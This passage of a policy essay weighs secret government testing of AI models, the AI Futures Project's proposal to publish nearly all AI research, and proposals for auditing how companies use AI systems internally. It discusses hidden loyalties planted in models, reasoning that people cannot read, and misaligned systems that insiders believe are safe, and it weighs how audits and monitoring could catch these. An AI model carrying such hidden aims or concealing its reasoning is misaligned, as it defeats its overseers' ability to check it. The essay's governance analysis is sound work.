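The US government also examines leading AI models before release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving officials access to top models for up to 30 days beforehand. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the website Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

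Secret rules can do little to reassure the public. If Ostler announced that its new system had completed federal testing, its customers would not know whether that meant a month of hard questions or a short meeting, or whether any system had ever failed. Competitors could not tell whether officials had treated them alike. California, New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict, but they cannot easily judge this if the rules are secret.

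There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of the framework private. The government has the same reason as AVERI to hide its test questions from developers, and a list of tests for weapons-related abilities would show attackers what officials were worried about and what they had overlooked. Some tests may depend on classified information. Companies may also be more open about unreleased models if they know the findings will stay confidential, which matters more when taking part is voluntary. The government, like the companies, may not want outsiders to treat a first attempt as a promise.

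These reasons justify hiding the tests and many of the results. They are much weaker reasons to hide which companies are covered, how long a review lasts, what officials may ask for, and what they can do if they dislike the answer. Those rules would probably fit on a few pages, and publishing them would help nobody cheat. It would also tell the public whether officials ask companies about their long-term plans or only about their models, which people currently have no way of knowing.

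## The proposal to publish almost all AI research

Judges, auditors and officials can see more of a company's files than the public can, so the public has to trust them. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, wants to remove most of the need for that trust. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends how the world should handle superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan would depend on a deal between the United States and China. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo named the deal's second principle, after buying time, as "total research transparency", under which almost everything that AI researchers do would become public immediately.

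The proposal covers only research, but its supporters make a strong case against checking AI companies in private, and much of that case also applies to plans.

### The case against private checks

Kokotajlo set out part of this case in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically had a new ability three to nine months before they announced it. He expected whoever built AGI first to hide it for longer and use it to build stronger systems. Its leaders would keep it secret because they feared that an announcement would cause a public backlash, speed up competitors or lead the government to shut them down. The few insiders who knew about the system would have to decide whether to trust it and which warnings to ignore.

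He doubted that whistleblowers would help. A whistleblower might get the project shut down if the company had hidden it from the president, so even unscrupulous leaders would tell the president early and ask for help with security. The president would then regard anyone who talked as a traitor.

Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a system with the wrong aims that the people in charge believed to be safe. If the system really was safe, those few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

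Kokotajlo had once opposed openness because he thought it would start a race that somebody careless would win. He changed his mind when he concluded that the competitors were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would learn the secrets anyway. His proposals were fairly moderate. Companies would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their systems reached an agreed score, they would publish their best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they used internally. They would also publish a safety case, a document arguing that their systems are safe, and let their staff criticise it online without asking permission. Kokotajlo expected this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for mistakes, but conceded that the same small group would still make the decisions.

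Ajeya Cotra argues from experience in an essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, which describes how METR prepared its 2026 report on the risks from AI agents inside four companies. The evaluators had to justify in advance why each fact they wanted to publish was connected to misalignment, so they had to build their questions around an argument they already had in mind. They could ask whether any model reasoned in an internal code that people cannot read (all four companies said no), but they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

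Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything. When they could talk to more colleagues, they heard many considerations they had missed. During METR's first exercise inside a company, only one employee knew how it was going, and for three weeks he hid what he knew in meetings with his own manager.

Evaluators who must say in advance what they want to examine will have trouble finding a deep secret, one they don't know exists. If the research were published, outsiders could browse it without knowing what they were looking for.

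### Four ways to run AI research under a treaty

Under the plan, any arrangement would have to meet three requirements. The United States and China must each be able to see how the other uses its computing power, so that neither has to trust the other. The weights of advanced models must be safe from foreign governments. And the public must keep access to the most advanced models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results. The last requirement would forbid Ostler's third step even if nobody read the memo.

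The authors compare four arrangements and estimate how much progress in algorithms, the methods for building and training AI, would get out under each.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of algorithms that gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on a guarded site, while the public may get redacted reports | About 47% |
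| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send messages out | About 14% |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, since there is none | Not applicable |

The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of better training data, much of which would stay secret. The authors call the estimates very rough and say they are not security experts. If the figures are about right, publishing everything would release only 20 percentage points more than guarding the site, because researchers who go home take ideas with them. Preventing that would mean keeping researchers on site, and then everyone outside would have to take the auditors' word for what is happening.

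The case for publishing almost all AI research depends on whether bad regulation is a greater danger than secret AI projects. The proposal is based on the view that it is. Officials writing rules for AI can currently get up-to-date advice only from employees of the companies they regulate.

### What would become public

Companies would still own their data centres, but they would do all their training and experiments on special research campuses watched by American and Chinese auditors. Ordinary data centres would run only approved models for customers. This requires knowing where the chips are. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly from manufacturers' customer records.

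Each campus would keep three stores of information. The first, which no human could look into, would hold model weights, some of the training data and a few technical settings. The second would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems. The third, open to the public, would record everything that entered or left the campus. Anyone could ask for something from the second store, or ask an AI to read through it and write a report, and the answer would go into the public store.

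Data could leave the campus at only about one megabyte per second, and people would bid for a share of that capacity. The limit is meant to protect the weights. A trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take more than 11 days to send out, even using the whole connection, and the public could see the transfer. The limit would barely restrict text, since a megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words. In practice, almost all algorithms would become public immediately.

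Experiments and training runs would be open too. Outsiders could buy computing time on a campus and get the same access as a company's own researchers. They could test a half-trained model, for example, or watch how quickly its errors were falling.

### Loyalties hidden inside a model

A company could secretly train its AI to favour the company's owners or a political party, and ordinary users might never notice. Cotra thinks this matters because governments and armies may come to depend on these systems. According to the proposal, open research would almost eliminate the danger. Monitors from two rival countries would record every training step, so there would be evidence if a company lied about its model's aims. There would also be evidence if a government lied, unless the United States and China conspired.

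Publishing almost all AI research would make it much riskier to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, since any of thousands of people might find it, but would not rule it out. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* defends the plan against a critic who works on policy at Google DeepMind. In the discussion below it, one of its authors conceded that most of the training data, an obvious place to plant a loyalty, would sit in the locked store, where only AI systems could examine it fully. Some readers would rather have the finished weights, because researchers have more tools for examining those and because code and data may not show what a model has learned from reinforcement learning.

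### Whether open research would reveal a strategy

Open research would let outsiders learn early about any plan that requires experiments. Everyone would see Ostler automating its own research. Under the proposal, outsiders in 2021 and 2022 could have watched Anthropic teach its models to write code and use tools. They might also have read Kaplan's roadmap, since the proposal covers research documents. They could have added up the computing time Anthropic spent on safety, although they would have argued about which experiments counted.

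Computing records also help narrow down what a company could be planning. A company that claims to be preparing a medical system but has never trained a model on medical data is probably not preparing one. This check works best for plans that need a lot of computing, because a company could do small-scale early work on the 1.5% of chips that nobody had traced.

Ostler's third step depends on its systems being well ahead of everyone else's. If competitors could read its methods, Ostler would struggle to stay ahead for long, so publication would make the plan much harder to carry out. But publication would not reveal the plan, and the directors could keep their memo and wait for the treaty to collapse.

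The rules would cover what enters and leaves a research campus, but many strategic decisions don't involve one. A company can set prices, buy a competitor, lobby a government or change its legal form without running experiments. If these rules had applied in 2017, Brockman's notes about the b-corp would have stayed private. Project Panama might have stayed secret too, because much of the training data would be in the locked store.

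Directors could even discuss a secret plan with an AI. The proposal would let most ordinary business use of AI leave no stored record, although only models behind the frontier could fully guarantee this. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that much would stay private from governments. He notes that the plan caps fully private consumer use worldwide at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, while allowing a million times as much computing without that protection. American and Chinese officials might therefore see more of the board's discussions than Ostler's customers would.

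Bostrom welcomed openness about aims but worried about openness in technology. Total research transparency does nearly the opposite, because it publishes companies' techniques and lets them keep their aims secret. This focus is reasonable, since the proposal is meant to regulate what companies build, and a training run is harder to fake than a mission statement. But a customer deciding whether to believe Ostler's website would learn more from the board's minutes than from the company's code, and publishing the minutes would usually reveal less to competitors.

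### Theft, rivals, misuse and incentives

Publishing algorithms would help any government running a secret AI project. The authors accept this, but think it is extremely hard to keep algorithms from a determined government anyway. They mainly propose limiting the invention of new algorithms, so that most progress comes from using more computing power, which is easier to count.

Publishing the research would also help rivals. Under the treaty this is partly intended, because rivals who caught up would still have to obey the limits on progress, and no company or country could dominate the others. Without a treaty, the objection is stronger. Kokotajlo argues that competitors would learn the secrets anyway, but this argument is weaker for smaller American companies, and published results would show them which research was worth copying.

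The proposal is to publish code but not weights, because of the risk of misuse. Training a finished model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less computing power than building a similar model from published code. A published technique might still improve open models that people have already downloaded, and nobody could withdraw it.

Séb Krier, the critic at Google DeepMind, objected that the proposal would destroy the commercial incentive to develop new algorithms. The authors replied that this was "a feature, not a bug". They want fewer new algorithms, because nobody can forget an algorithm once it exists. They also expect companies to drop risky research that would bring no lasting advantage. For example, a company might develop models whose reasoning people cannot read because it fears that a competitor is doing so. If it could see that no competitor was, it could drop the work.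 Some commercial incentive would remain, since the first company to use a new method would still have a head start with customers.

Another problem, which the authors acknowledge, is that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests of how their models misbehave, because they could no longer hide the results.

Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order" because it would wipe out some of the most valuable secrets in the world and much of America's lead over China. She expects the world to settle for outside auditing, which is her own job. The authors expect the leading companies and much of the US government to resist, and one of them says the rest of the plan would still work with a less open arrangement. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagreed with parts of the plan but loved its push for transparency.

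### Telling particular people particular facts

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Apollo Research, take a middle position in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They studied internal deployment, in which a company uses an AI system that nobody outside the company can use. They warned that companies might reduce outside access to their best systems to gain on competitors, and might keep some systems in-house for good, which is what Ostler plans to do in the third step.

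They recommend that each company have a board to oversee internal deployment and decide who learns what. The board could be an outside body or a team within a government agency.

| Recipient | What they would learn |
|---|---|
| Staff allowed to use the system | What it can do, what safety work the company has done, and the rules for using it |
| A government agency | All of that, plus results of tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards and the emergency plans |
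| The public | An outline of the safety rules, and perhaps who sits on the board |

In the most serious cases the agency could veto a decision. Companies might accept this in return for help with security, energy supplies or permits. The public would learn so little because Stix and colleagues worry that telling it more would feed a race, a worry Kokotajlo had dropped.

The agency would learn that Ostler had a system it wasn't selling, and the rules for using it might show what Ostler was using it for. That is far more than California learns from the summaries it now receives. This information would probably come too late to catch the plan itself, because the documents would describe a system about to go into use, and Ostler's board might have approved the third step years earlier. The arrangement also leaves the judgement to a few officials and company insiders, which Kokotajlo thinks is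 very dangerous. Its advantage is that a single government could introduce it without a treaty.

### Evidence that leaders explain away

*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay drafted with several AI systems and published under the name Algorism, objects that publishing evidence does not oblige anyone to act on it. It cites the plan's own failure scenarios, in which the monitoring works but people fail to do their part. Regulators defer to companies, officials approve weak safety cases because they want to succeed, and one leader decides to race ahead and dares the world to stop him.

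The proposed remedy is for leaders to adopt a code of conduct before a crisis, including promises to tell the truth when it is against their interests and to repair the harm they cause. This remedy is weaker than the diagnosis, because a leader who would explain away a warning would probably sign the code too, and outsiders would then have to check whether the leader was keeping it.

The critic of the deal thinks it needs a procedure for settling disputes. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release, and the whole world notices because research is open. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on one. The critic points out that international agreements usually exist to replace such bargaining. One of the plan's authors answered that open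 research followed by muddling through would still be a big improvement on the present, and invited better ideas.

Company plans raise the same difficulty. Brockman's notes have been public since January 2026, and people still disagree about what he meant. If Ostler's memo became public, the company could say it was a contingency plan the board never expected to use. An advantage of publication is that a former director or an investor might contradict this, but a court, a regulator or the customers would still have to act. Open research would make it easier for customers to act, because competitors could copy Ostler's methods and customers could switch to them.
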